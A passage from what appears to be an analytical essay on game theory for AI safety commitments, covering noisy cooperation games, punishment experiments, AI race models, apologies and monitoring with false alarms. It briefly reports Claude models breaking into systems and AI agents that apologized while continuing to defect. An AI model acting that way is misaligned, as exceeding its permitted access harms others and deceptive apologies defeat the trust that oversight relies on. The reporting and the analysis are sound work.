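where b is the benefit of a cooperative move to the other side, c is its cost and ε is the error rate. Cooperation must be worth 2.05 times its cost when 1 per cent of moves go wrong, 2.28 times at 5 per cent and 2.61 times at 10 per cent. Zagorsky and colleagues also found that higher error rates can dramatically reduce the chance that a population ends up cooperating at all. The value of cooperation matters just as much. At 5 per cent errors, the Forgiver mixture emerged from 33 per cent of starting points when the benefit was twice the cost, and from 93 per cent when it was five times the cost.

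These simulations treat the population as infinitely large. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) looks at finite populations, which are closer to the case of a few AI developers. In its model, all N players use the same rule until one player tries a new rule. The new rule then either takes over or disappears, with odds that depend on the scores. Even a new rule that is only as good as the old one takes over by luck with probability 1/N. Stewart and Plotkin call the old rule robust if no new rule has a better chance than that.

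Within a broad family of rules, they found, only generous ones are robust. A generous player makes sure that its score and its rival's satisfy

rival's score − R = χ × (own score − R),

where R is again the payoff from mutual cooperation and χ is a number between 0 and 1. If χ is 0.5, then for every point by which the rival falls short of R, the generous player falls short by 2. That looks like a terrible bargain. It works because generous players get the full R from each other, and in a large population they mostly meet each other. The rival, meanwhile, also loses by defecting. At χ = 0 the rival would get R whatever it did, and that much forgiveness is not robust.

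When differences in score have only a weak effect on who copies whom, the condition for robustness is

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

In a population of 100, χ has to be at least 0.51, so a generous player can safely lose almost 2 points for each point its rival loses. With six players, the number of companies that signed the White House Accord, the minimum χ is 0.64 and the limit is about 1.6 points. With three players, the limit is 1.25 points. With two, χ has to be 1, which is plain tit-for-tat, so neither player can be generous. The limit is lower in small groups because each generous player meets the exploiter in a larger share of its games.

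Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations that could evolve any rule based only on the previous round. All but the very small populations spent more than a hundred times as long near the robust generous rules as expected by chance.

Another mathematical result favours forgiveness. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) asked which rules can repel an invasion of a given size by any mixture of other rules, when players are patient and mistakes are rare. Win-stay, lose-shift passes this test, but rules that never forgive, such as grim trigger, fail it. However, Stewart and Plotkin found a rule that can displace win-stay, lose-shift in a finite population. The theory therefore supports forgiveness more firmly than it supports any one forgiving rule.

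### People who know that mistakes happen

People are more lenient when they know that a defection may have been an accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted about eight rounds on average, and participants changed partners between games. In most sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability that the players knew. Players were told when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they couldn't be certain whether a partner's defection was a slip.

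The table gives results from the last four games of each session, with a benefit of cooperation four times its cost.

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in which players cooperated | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Went back to cooperating after defecting in response | 19% | 47% | 32% |

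Players cooperated about as much at the lower error rate as they did without errors. They cooperated less at the higher rate, even though they were still more lenient than in the error-free game.

Lenient rules also did well. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which rules people were using and what each rule would earn against that mixture of opponents. When one move in eight was reversed, tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points per game, tit-for-tat 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Almost a quarter of the players still seem to have defected all the time, perhaps because they never cooperated long enough to learn that they could earn more. When the benefit of cooperation was only 1.5 times its cost, constant defection was both the most popular rule and the most profitable. So here too, forgiveness earns more only if there is enough to gain from cooperating.

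The lenient players were also a little lucky that nobody seems to have tried defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats, which would have earned slightly more than any of them did. A company with a strategy department and a lot to gain might try it.

The main finding held up when Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016. That is the only repetition listed in FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replication studies, which counts it as successful. Exactly which rules people follow is less certain. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data in *It's Payback Time* and found that Payback, a rule similar to tit-for-tat, explains most of the behaviour that had counted as evidence for tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, although it does well in theory.

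People don't necessarily respond to a clear threat as the theory predicts, either. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that their opponent was a computer playing grim trigger, so they knew how it would respond to a defection. Only 1 to 3 per cent always behaved as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. The discount-factor thresholds worked out earlier are therefore a guide to incentives but a poor way to predict what any particular person will do.

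### Punishing on a faulty record

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish only by defecting. In public-goods experiments, each member of a group decides how much money to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, and can then pay to reduce another member's earnings without cutting their own contribution.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested how such penalties work when records are unreliable. They put 339 students in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 20 points or contribute them all, which gave every member of the group 10 points. Everyone earned 30 points if all contributed and 20 if nobody did. In half the conditions, one contribution in ten appeared on the public record as no contribution. Ordinary punishment took 3 points from the target for every 1 the punisher gave up, up to a limit.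 Severe punishment took 6 points for every 1, with no limit per round.

| | Average contribution, accurate records | Average contribution, 10% false records | Average earnings, accurate records | Average earnings, 10% false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary punishment | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Severe punishment | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

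When records were unreliable, punishment still made people contribute more, but ordinary punishment cost the groups more than the extra contributions were worth. People who were punished despite having contributed became less likely to contribute in the next round. Severe punishment discouraged these people less and left fewer real offenders to punish, so the groups ended up about as well off as they would have been without punishment. Each condition had only about 20 groups, and the harm from ordinary punishment is less certain than the averages suggest. It is statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in a simple comparison of group averages.

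People might be expected to punish less when they know that their information is poor. In Bonn, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, found the opposite. They put 192 people in groups of four for ten rounds and varied how often players saw the true contributions of the others. With fully accurate information, players punished on 12.8 per cent of the occasions when they could. They did so on 17.5 per cent when the information was 90 per cent accurate, and on 25.2 per cent when it was only 50 per cent accurate. Each punishment was a little milder, but the total still rose. (The difference between full and 50 per cent accuracy is statistically significant, while the 90 per cent condition doesn't differ clearly from either.)

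People who could punish but whose information was right only half the time earned 31.2 units per round. Groups with equally bad information and no way to punish contributed an average of 8.8 units each, which works out to earnings of about 35.3 under the game's formula. At 90 per cent accuracy, contributions stayed high, but Grechenig and colleagues judged earnings to be similar to those in a game without punishment, so the gains from punishment roughly covered its costs.

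In both experiments players could not identify who had punished them, so they could not take revenge. AI companies and states usually know who has penalized them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let punished players punish back. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a version without punishment. Nikiforakis's working paper *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004) reports that cooperation declined both in groups that stayed together and among strangers, and that participants squandered their money in confrontations. A separate penalty can therefore lead to escalation too.

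### What changes with a handful of companies

The evolutionary results are the hardest to apply to AI developers. In the models, players copy whoever is doing well, and new rules appear at random. A developer chooses its policy deliberately, can revise it as soon as a rival does, and doesn't disappear after a few bad rounds. The models therefore can't predict which rule developers will adopt, but they show which rules let an exploiter profit, and that weakness matters however a developer chose its rule.

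The number of rounds is another difference. Axelrod's matches ran from 63 to 308 moves, which would take decades in AI development if each round were a release lasting several months. The eight-round games at Harvard are much closer to what developers face, and Zagorsky and colleagues got broadly similar results with games of 10 moves and of 1,000. However, the Harvard participants played around ten games each, so they could learn from their failures with one partner before meeting the next, while a company or state that ruins relations with its main rival can't start again with a new one.

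All of these studies also measure success by what the players earn, which is a poor measure of safety. In the noisy rerun of Axelrod's tournament, the winner defected in 39 per cent of its moves. If each of those defections were a skipped safety test, the winner's high score would not mean that the public was safe.

Developers have a considerable advantage over most of these players because they can talk to each other. Andrighetto et al. studied a public-goods game with counter-punishment, similar to Nikiforakis's, and allowed communication in some versions. Contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could counter-punish. Talking gives an accused company a chance to explain an apparent breach before anyone retaliates. The regular meetings that the accord requires could provide that chance, although a company with a valuable secret has more reason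 to mislead the others than a student playing for a few dollars.

A group can also decide on penalties together. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, compared individual punishment with punishment by majority vote. Voting produced more cooperation and higher earnings, whether or not the records were accurate, mainly because it curbed the punishment of people who had contributed. The six signatories could similarly require a majority to agree that a breach took place before anyone imposes a penalty. Voting would help less if the companies all relied on the same mistaken report, or if most of them stood to gain from weakening the accused. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, have no majority to consult unless they bring in someone else.

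## Models of an AI race in which developers punish unsafe rivals

In the games described so far, a player that breaches a commitment always has something left to lose, because another round may follow. An AI race might instead end with a prize so large that later rounds hardly matter. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied such races since 2019. In their models, a developer that cuts corners can win before retaliation does it much harm, so penalties that slow it down work better than cutting corners in return.

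### A race for one large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic race. Two developers must each complete W steps of development, and in every round each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays a cost c and completes one step. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two share each round's market revenue, b, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes a prize, B, and if they finish together they split it. A developer that always chooses UNSAFE has a probability p_r of losing everything it earned in a disaster.

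If each developer makes the same choice throughout, the row developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p_r) × [sB/2W + b/2] |

An unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds to finish, which is why its prize per round is multiplied by s.

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000, with W = 100 for a short race. With these values, two safe developers each get 51 points a round (50 + 2 − 1), while a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 0.6 (1.6 − 1). An unsafe developer gets 152.4 × (1 − p_r) against a safe rival and 77 × (1 − p_r) against another unsafe one.

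| Disaster probability | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers end up with 30.8 instead of 51.

Han and colleagues model 100 developers who race in random pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. When the prize is much larger than the revenue, the population comes to adopt whichever approach earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. At a disaster probability of 0.6, unsafe developers average 45.9 points against that mix and safe ones average 25.8, so unsafe development spreads.

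| Region | Disaster probability when s = 1.5 | What spreads | What would earn developers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | above 0.78 | safety | safety |
| II | 0.33 to 0.78 | racing | safety |
| III | below 0.33 | racing | racing |

In general, the lower boundary is 1 − 1/s and the upper one is 1 − 1/(3s). Developers act against their collective interest only in region II. In region I the danger alone deters them from unsafe development, and in region III the extra speed is worth the risk.

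Region II grows as more developers join each race. Its lower boundary does not change, but its upper boundary rises to 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where N is the number of developers and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The upper boundary rises because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins the race. With five developers, safety spreads unaided only if the disaster probability is above 0.94.

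### Why copying the breach comes too late

Han and colleagues also tried a conditionally safe developer, which plays tit-for-tat. In the short race this hardly helps.

The unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round. From then on both developers are unsafe and equally fast, so the rival stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Retaliation reduces the rival's payoff, before allowing for disasters, from 152.4 points a round to 152.0, and raises the retaliator's from 0.6 to about 2. Exposure also has little effect if the unsafe developer loses only its market revenue, because it would still get 150 points a round if it lost that revenue every time.

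Copying a rival's behaviour works better in a very long race. If W, the number of rounds, is a million, the prize adds next to nothing per round, and nearly all of a developer's payoff comes from revenue. A conditionally safe developer gets 1 point a round against another conditionally safe developer and about 2 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 2 × (1 − p_r) against either type, where p_r is the probability of a disaster. Conditional safety therefore spreads when 1 + 2 > 4 × (1 − p_r), which requires p_r to be above 0.25, while unconditional safety requires it to be above 0.64.

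The 0.25 threshold is too favourable to retaliation in kind because it is based on the assumption that the retaliator can cut the same corners as its rival without risking disaster. In a version of the model where a disaster ruins both developers, the threshold rises to 0.5. Above that same point, developers earn more if they all act safely than if they all race.

### Slowing an unsafe rival

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) introduced a punisher that always keeps its own safeguards. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, the punisher reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. The paper's examples of penalties are reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to collaborate.

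If the penalty slows both sides equally, the punisher still loses the race because it was already slower, but it can greatly delay the rival's victory.

| Speed lost by each side | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Disaster probability above which punishers beat unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | about 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | never | 0.33 |

The thresholds come from the formula 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), where r is the number of rounds until the unsafe developer wins. (The paper prints 2Wr, but its derivation gives 2W/r.) In the last row, both developers come to a standstill, and punishers beat unsafe developers throughout region II. Punishment can therefore work even when it greatly harms the punisher. In ordinary social dilemmas, by contrast, Han and colleagues point out that punishment promotes cooperation only when it harms the punisher much less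 than the target.

Penalties are more effective still when they slow the punisher less. If punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 (s_α) and its unsafe rival's by 1 (s_β), the punisher moves at 0.7 steps a round and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. It gets about 71 points a round and the rival fewer than 2. Such penalties work in region II, but they are just as effective in region III, where they do harm. At a disaster probability of 0.1, two unsafe developers would each get 69 points a round, but punishers drive them out and get only 51 each. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

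A penalty of s_β = 1 is severe, though, because it removes two thirds of an unsafe developer's speed. Cutting off the developer's supply of chips might slow it that much, but a critical news story is unlikely to.

Punishers also have a free-rider problem. When no developer is unsafe, safe developers who never punish earn the same as punishers, so punishers can gradually disappear by chance. Unsafe developers then return. This cycle repeats where punishers can beat unsafe developers but safe developers who don't punish can't.

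The paper also models rewarders, developers that slow themselves down to speed up safe rivals. Rewards don't suppress useful risk-taking in region III, but they help against unsafe developers only if they speed the recipient up by more than they slow the giver down. In most of region II, they are no more effective than punishment. Rewarders also remain rare, because developers earn more by accepting rewards without giving any.

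### Punishing only those who promised

The punishers in the 2020 paper penalize every unsafe developer, including those that never promised to be safe, so they aren't retaliating for a breach. In the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers first decide whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that then breaks it can be punished.

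Some developers in the model refuse to make a safety commitment and race openly, while others refuse but act safely anyway. Among those that commit, some break the commitment, some keep it but never punish rivals that break it, and some keep it and punish those rivals. The last two kinds act unsafely when a rival refuses to commit.

The paper compares a cheap penalty, with s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, and a costly one, with both equal to 1.

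| | Cheap punishment | Costly punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Punish anyone who is unsafe** | safety spreads through much of region III, where racing would earn more | racing persists in much of region II |
| **Punish only broken commitments** | racing in region III, safety in region II | racing in region III and less of it in region II, though some developers commit and cheat |

The payoffs explain why consent makes such a difference. When a committed punisher meets a developer that openly refuses, there is no agreement, both are unsafe, and each gets 77 × (1 − p_r). Two refusers get the same, while two committed punishers get 51, less the small cost of making the agreement. So committing pays only if

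51 > 77 × (1 − p_r),

which means a disaster probability above about 0.34. That is almost exactly the boundary between regions II and III. Where speed is worth the risk, developers refuse the commitment and nobody punishes them. Where it isn't, refusing earns them only the poor payoff of a mutual race.

The penalty is still necessary to stop developers from promising safety and then racing. Without a penalty, as in the White House Accord, a developer that cheats in this way would get 61 points a round against a safe developer. With the costly penalty, a cheat facing a punisher at p_r = 0.6 gets about 22 points a round, and the punisher loses about 1. Against an even mix of cheats and punishers, cheats do slightly better than punishers, which fits the paper's finding that some cheats survive.

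Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalty, so that the other developer lost nothing by punishing. Lowering s_β from 1 to 0.5 reduced over-regulation when the institution punished everyone, but made the penalty less effective in region II. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) compares no punishment, unconditional punishment and punishment of broken commitments over a range of speeds, and finds that the advantage of commitments persists.

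Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, concludes that companies should be free to make safety agreements and should face no repercussions if they decline. This approach is appealing partly because regulators don't have to estimate the risk of a new technology before the data exist. Developers still have to learn whether committing is worthwhile. In the model they learn by copying whoever has earned more, but real developers can't run hundreds of races to find out how often races end in disaster.

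There is a bigger problem with relying on consent. Developers in these models count only their own payoffs, and so does the papers' measure of social welfare. Suppose every disaster also cost the public h times what it cost the developer. Racing would then be worth its risk only if the disaster probability were below

(1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

With s = 1.5 and h = 10, that limit is 0.03, but the developers would keep refusing to commit up to 0.33. Consent protects them from excessive punishment, but it doesn't protect the public from companies that all prefer to race. Protecting the public would require a rule that every company has to follow.

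### When some developers have more influence

In all these models, any developer is equally likely to race or copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead models up to about a thousand developers on networks, where each one races and copies only its neighbours. Each developer follows either a safe or an unsafe strategy, with no option to punish others.

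A regular grid, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. But unsafe development in region II was much less common, though still present, in networks where a few hubs have far more connections than everyone else. The hubs tended to develop safely in the short race.

This may be because an unsafe hub loses income when its neighbours copy it, while a safe hub gains. At a disaster probability of 0.5, an unsafe hub gets 76 points from each safe neighbour, but its success leads those neighbours to copy it, which cuts its income from each to 38.5. When a safe hub's unsafe neighbours copy it, its income from each rises from 0.6 to 51. This advantage depends on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided the total by the number of neighbours, the networks behaved much like the regular grid.

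They also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In region II of the short race, converting these hubs sharply increased safety among the other developers. In region III, it reduced useful innovation, but by less and more gradually. In the long race, converting only the biggest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where taking risks would have earned them more.

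This is encouraging for anyone hoping that one respected company can set an example. But far fewer companies are racing at the frontier, and a company that sees its biggest rival being careful may try to overtake it instead.

### What an apology has to cost

A side that breaks an agreement may be able to avoid punishment by making amends. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other side gains 2. Games last ten rounds on average, and 5 per cent of moves go wrong.

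A player using the tested strategy first proposes an agreement to cooperate and gives up 1 point to arrange it. If the player then defects by mistake, it apologizes by giving the other player 2 points, and the agreement continues. A player that defects without apologizing loses 2.5 points as a penalty, and the relationship ends.

This strategy was in use 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the agreement and its penalty but kept the apologies, the share of apologizers fell to 23 per cent. Defectors who accepted apologies but never made any became the most common players, at 48 per cent. Without an agreement, apologizers could avoid being displaced by these defectors only if the benefit of cooperation was more than about six times its cost. Apologies therefore worked much better when players who refused to apologize faced a penalty.

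Apologies also had to take away enough points to deter deliberate cheating. Some players accept the agreement, defect in every round and apologize each time. Such a player gains 2 points per round and loses the points deducted for apologizing, while an honest player gains 2 and loses 1 by cooperating. If apologizing took away fewer points than cooperating, constant cheating would be the better strategy. After allowing for errors and the points spent arranging the agreement, an apology must take away at least about 1.08 points, and the penalty for not apologizing must be above roughly 2.15.

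*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which players decide what to do after an agreement breaks down. Without apologies, the most successful players kept the agreement until somebody broke it and then defected for the rest of the game. This revenge worked better than refusing to play on, and usually better than returning to tit-for-tat.

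Apologies worked better than revenge when the apologizer lost more points than by cooperating, and best when the loss was also smaller than the 4-point penalty for breaking the agreement. When apologies were too small, players who repeatedly defected and apologized took over, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone. When 10 per cent of moves were errors, revenge became the better choice again once an apology reached about 7 points. Players could also set their own standards, and those who demanded a bigger apology than they offered always did badly.

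In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a developer gains 2 points by breaching a commitment once while its rival keeps it. An apology must therefore take at least 2 points from the developer to remove the gain, and giving the rival 3 points would fully compensate it. If rivals noticed only half of all breaches, the minimum would rise to 4, because the developer would lose the points only when caught. A company whose model had broken into a competitor's system might, for example, pay for the repairs and an outside investigation.

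Verbal apologies are less reliable than paid ones. *From Apology to Action* (2026) compared the two among AI agents playing a similar game and found that some agents apologized and went on defecting. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* points out that apologies can also work without payment if they are impossible to fake. An AI company might come close to this by giving investigators its full system logs.

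In both models of apology, mistakes happen when a player makes a move it didn't intend. Like contrition, apology does little when the accused developer doesn't think it broke its promise.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The punisher in the 2020 model always knows whether its rival was unsafe in the previous round. Suppose it instead makes one mistake and punishes a safe rival with a penalty of s_β = 1. The rival makes no progress for one round, while the punisher advances 0.7 steps. If both are safe from then on, that lead is enough for the punisher to finish first and win the whole prize.

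A developer could make such a "mistake" on purpose. Han and colleagues model only safe developers responding to unsafe conduct, though they acknowledge that companies might interfere with each other for bad reasons, for example through cyberattacks. The more decisive a penalty is, the more important it is that someone other than the rival who would benefit decides when to use it.

The models also fix the size of the prize and who receives it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context. It suggests that shared safety benchmarks, joint testing and agreements to share exceptional profits could make AI development less like a race.

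If the basic model were changed so that the winner shared a quarter of the prize with the runner-up, the upper boundary of region II would fall from 0.78 to about 0.53. Safety would then spread without punishment over a much wider range of risks.

Region III also depends heavily on how the models count payoffs. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones, but they win it in 67 rounds instead of 100, so their average per round is higher. Averaging per round makes sense if another race begins as soon as one ends. If the prize can be won only once, the total per race is a better measure. By that measure, two safe developers get 5,100 points each, and two unsafe ones get 5,133 × (1 − p_r). Racing is then better for them only if p_r, the probability of disaster, is below 0.7 per cent, unless getting the prize sooner is valuable in itself. Penalties that only delay an unsafe winner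 would also lose most of their effect.

The model also assumes a population of developers that copy one another. Two companies that think ahead would weigh the payoffs differently. If the disaster probability is above 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67 here, a developer that is sure its rival will be safe does best by being safe too. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the population still ends up racing because a safe developer does so badly against an unsafe rival. Two companies could avoid that outcome by verifying each other's conduct, without threatening anyone. Below 0.67, verification alone wouldn't be enough, because each company would be tempted to be unsafe even if it were sure its rival would be safe.

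Recent experiments have begun to test how players behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people's choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. A simple evolutionary model reproduced the general pattern, but it fitted the data better with more noise than first assumed. Some unsafe development therefore seems to be a reaction to a rival, and not only the result of a fixed appetite for risk. If so, early restraint has a value that models with only fixed strategies leave out.

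AI systems don't necessarily make the choices an evolutionary model predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared such a model with a version of the language model Qwen. The evolutionary model predicted unsafe choices 99.2 per cent of the time at low risk, 98.0 per cent at medium risk and 1.9 per cent at high risk. Qwen never chose unsafely at any risk level when the game was described as technology development. When the same payoffs were presented with other stories, it chose unsafely up to about a third of the time. This doesn't refute the evolutionary model, which predicts how common strategies become in a changing population, not what a single player will do. But a company that asks an AI system for advice on retaliation has reason to check whether the advice changes with the wording of the question.

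## Punishing on doubtful evidence

Real developers and states, unlike the punishers in Han's race models, usually have to judge a rival by indirect signs, such as a leaked memo or a sudden rise in a data centre's power use. Some of these signs are false alarms.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose 5 per cent of rivals breach a commitment. Monitoring catches 80 per cent of them, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rivals that comply. Among 1,000 rivals, monitoring would flag 40 of the 50 in breach and 95 of the 950 that comply. Only 40 of the 135 flagged rivals, about 30 per cent, would be guilty.

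Because there are 19 honest rivals for every cheat, even monitoring with a modest error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. A developer that punished every flagged rival would punish 95 innocent ones and 40 cheats. That makes sense only if punishing a cheat does at least 2.4 times as much good as punishing an innocent rival does harm.

A second flag makes guilt much more likely if it is independent of the first. The odds of guilt are 1 to 19 before any flag. A breach sets off a flag 80 per cent of the time and compliance 10 per cent, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by eight. They become 8 to 19 after one flag and 64 to 19 after two, a probability of about 77 per cent. A third independent flag would raise the probability to 96 per cent.

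Two monitors can be misled by the same thing, though, just as two newspaper stories can rely on the same mistaken source. Suppose that when the first monitor flags an innocent rival, the same error misleads the second 60 per cent of the time. The second flag then raises the probability of guilt only from 30 to 36 per cent.

The result also depends on the rate of cheating among rivals. If half of them cheat, a rival flagged once is guilty 89 per cent of the time, but if only one in a hundred cheats, the figure is 7 per cent. Two governments with different estimates of that rate can therefore reasonably disagree about the same satellite picture, even if neither has misjudged the other's motives.

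A company searching its own records has the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the four Claude break-ins it reported before the White House Accord. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed some relevant records, and the company found the fourth only while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first pass was deliberately broad, so its flags were not accusations. But Anthropic could check every flagged transcript, while a rival that noticed suspicious traffic from outside could not.

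### Why it can make sense to punish the innocent

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter describe a way to sustain an agreement when nobody can identify a cheat. Their example is a cartel whose members have agreed to limit output to keep the price high. No firm can see what the others produce. They all see the market price, but it can fall either because a firm has produced too much or because demand is weak. When the price falls below a certain level, the firms compete freely for a fixed period, then return to the agreement.

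If the threat of punishment works, no firm cheats, so every firm knows that weak demand must have caused the low price. They all punish anyway, because if they ignored low prices whenever they believed everyone was honest, a firm could safely cheat and let the others blame the market.

The same scheme can be applied to two AI developers with the payoffs used so far (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) and a discount factor δ of 0.95. Both hear the same alarm, which sounds in 10 per cent of rounds when both keep the commitment and in 80 per cent when one breaches it. After an alarm, both drop the commitment for two rounds and then resume it.

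Let V be a developer's expected total while the commitment holds, and W its total at the start of a punishment. Then

V = 3 + 0.95 × (0.9V + 0.1W)

W = 1 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95² × V,

which gives V ≈ 53.7 and W ≈ 50.5. An alarm therefore costs each developer about 3.3 points. A breach gains 2 points at once, but it makes an alarm 70 percentage points more likely, and the punishment starts one round later. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.7 × 3.29 ≈ 2.19 points, so cheating doesn't pay, though only just. One round of punishment would not be enough, because the expected loss would be only about 1.2 points.

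A total of 53.7 points is worth the same as 2.69 points in every round forever. Permanent punishment lowers this average to 1.69. The expected loss from cheating is then about 9.2 points, far more than is needed to deter it. The first false alarm ends cooperation for good, on average after only ten rounds.

In general, if a is the chance of an alarm when everyone complies and L is the number of punishment rounds, the average payoff is

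P + (1 − δ)(R − P) / [(1 − δ) + δa(1 − δᴸ)].

The table compares alarms of different quality using this formula. In each row, L is the smallest number of rounds that deters a breach.

| Chance of alarm after a breach | Chance of alarm under compliance | Rounds of punishment needed | Average payoff | Share of rounds spent punishing, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 2.69 | 17% |
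| 64% | 1% | 2 | 2.96 | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 4 | 2.48 | 29% |
| 30% | 10% | 15 | 1.99 | 60% |
| 20% | 10% | no number is enough | 1.00 | – |

In the second row, the developers punish only after two independent alarms, each as reliable as the original, have sounded. They miss more breaches but recover almost all the benefit of cooperation. Like tit-for-two-tats, though, this doesn't suit a breach that does most of its damage at once.

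In the last row, where false alarms occur in 10 per cent of rounds, monitoring has to catch at least about a quarter of breaches for punishment to deter cheating. Below that, even permanent punishment doesn't deter, because false alarms will probably soon destroy the agreement anyway, so a cheat has little to lose.

After a false alarm, both developers know that neither cheated, and both would gain by skipping the punishment. But if they skip it, the threat is no longer credible. To prevent this, they would have to fix the length of the punishment in advance and leave themselves no easy way to cancel it. It isn't obvious how a government would defend that to its own voters.

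The second difficulty is that the punishment is retaliation in kind. In the two-round case, this leaves the public without the safeguard in one round out of six, even though nobody has cheated.

A separate penalty avoids this second problem if the alarm shows who is responsible, which the market price in Green and Porter's model did not. If each developer is monitored by an alarm as accurate as the original, a fine F must satisfy 0.95 × 0.7 × F ≥ 2, so it must be at least about 3 points. Each developer then loses about 0.29 points a round to false alarms. The average payoff is 2.71, about the same as before, and the safeguards stay in place. The fine should not go to the rival that raised the alarm, because that rival would gain from false accusations.

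### When each side sees different evidence

The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they start and stop punishing together. Rival states are more likely to have separate intelligence that they won't share with each other. Suppose each side monitors the other independently, with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round. If both sides comply, there is an 81 per cent chance that neither gets an alarm in a given round, a 1 per cent chance that both do, and an 18 per cent chance that only one does.

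If only A hears an alarm, it drops the commitment for two rounds. B sees an unexplained breach, probably hears an alarm too, and starts its punishment one round after A. When A returns to the commitment, B is still punishing, and A can't tell whether B is finishing a justified response or has begun to cheat. The two are then close to the feud between tit-for-tat players.

A might also decide not to punish at all. With a shared alarm, A punishes because it knows that B has heard the same alarm and is about to drop the commitment too. With a private alarm, A expects that B has complied, has heard nothing and will keep complying. The scheme is meant to make it unprofitable to breach while a rival complies, so A does better to ignore the alarm. But if both sides reason this way, neither expects to be punished for a breach.

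The two developers could instead agree to announce their alarms and treat any alarm as if both had heard it. The chance of a false alarm would then rise to 19 per cent a round, deterrence would require three rounds of punishment instead of two, and the average payoff would drop to about 2.32. The agreement would also depend on honesty, because a developer that wants to skip its safety tests for a while could announce an alarm that it never heard.

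How the sides obtain evidence matters as well as its accuracy. An inspector whose findings both sides receive and trust may be more useful than a slightly more accurate spy. How far such inspection is possible for AI depends on what there is to inspect.

### What outsiders can check

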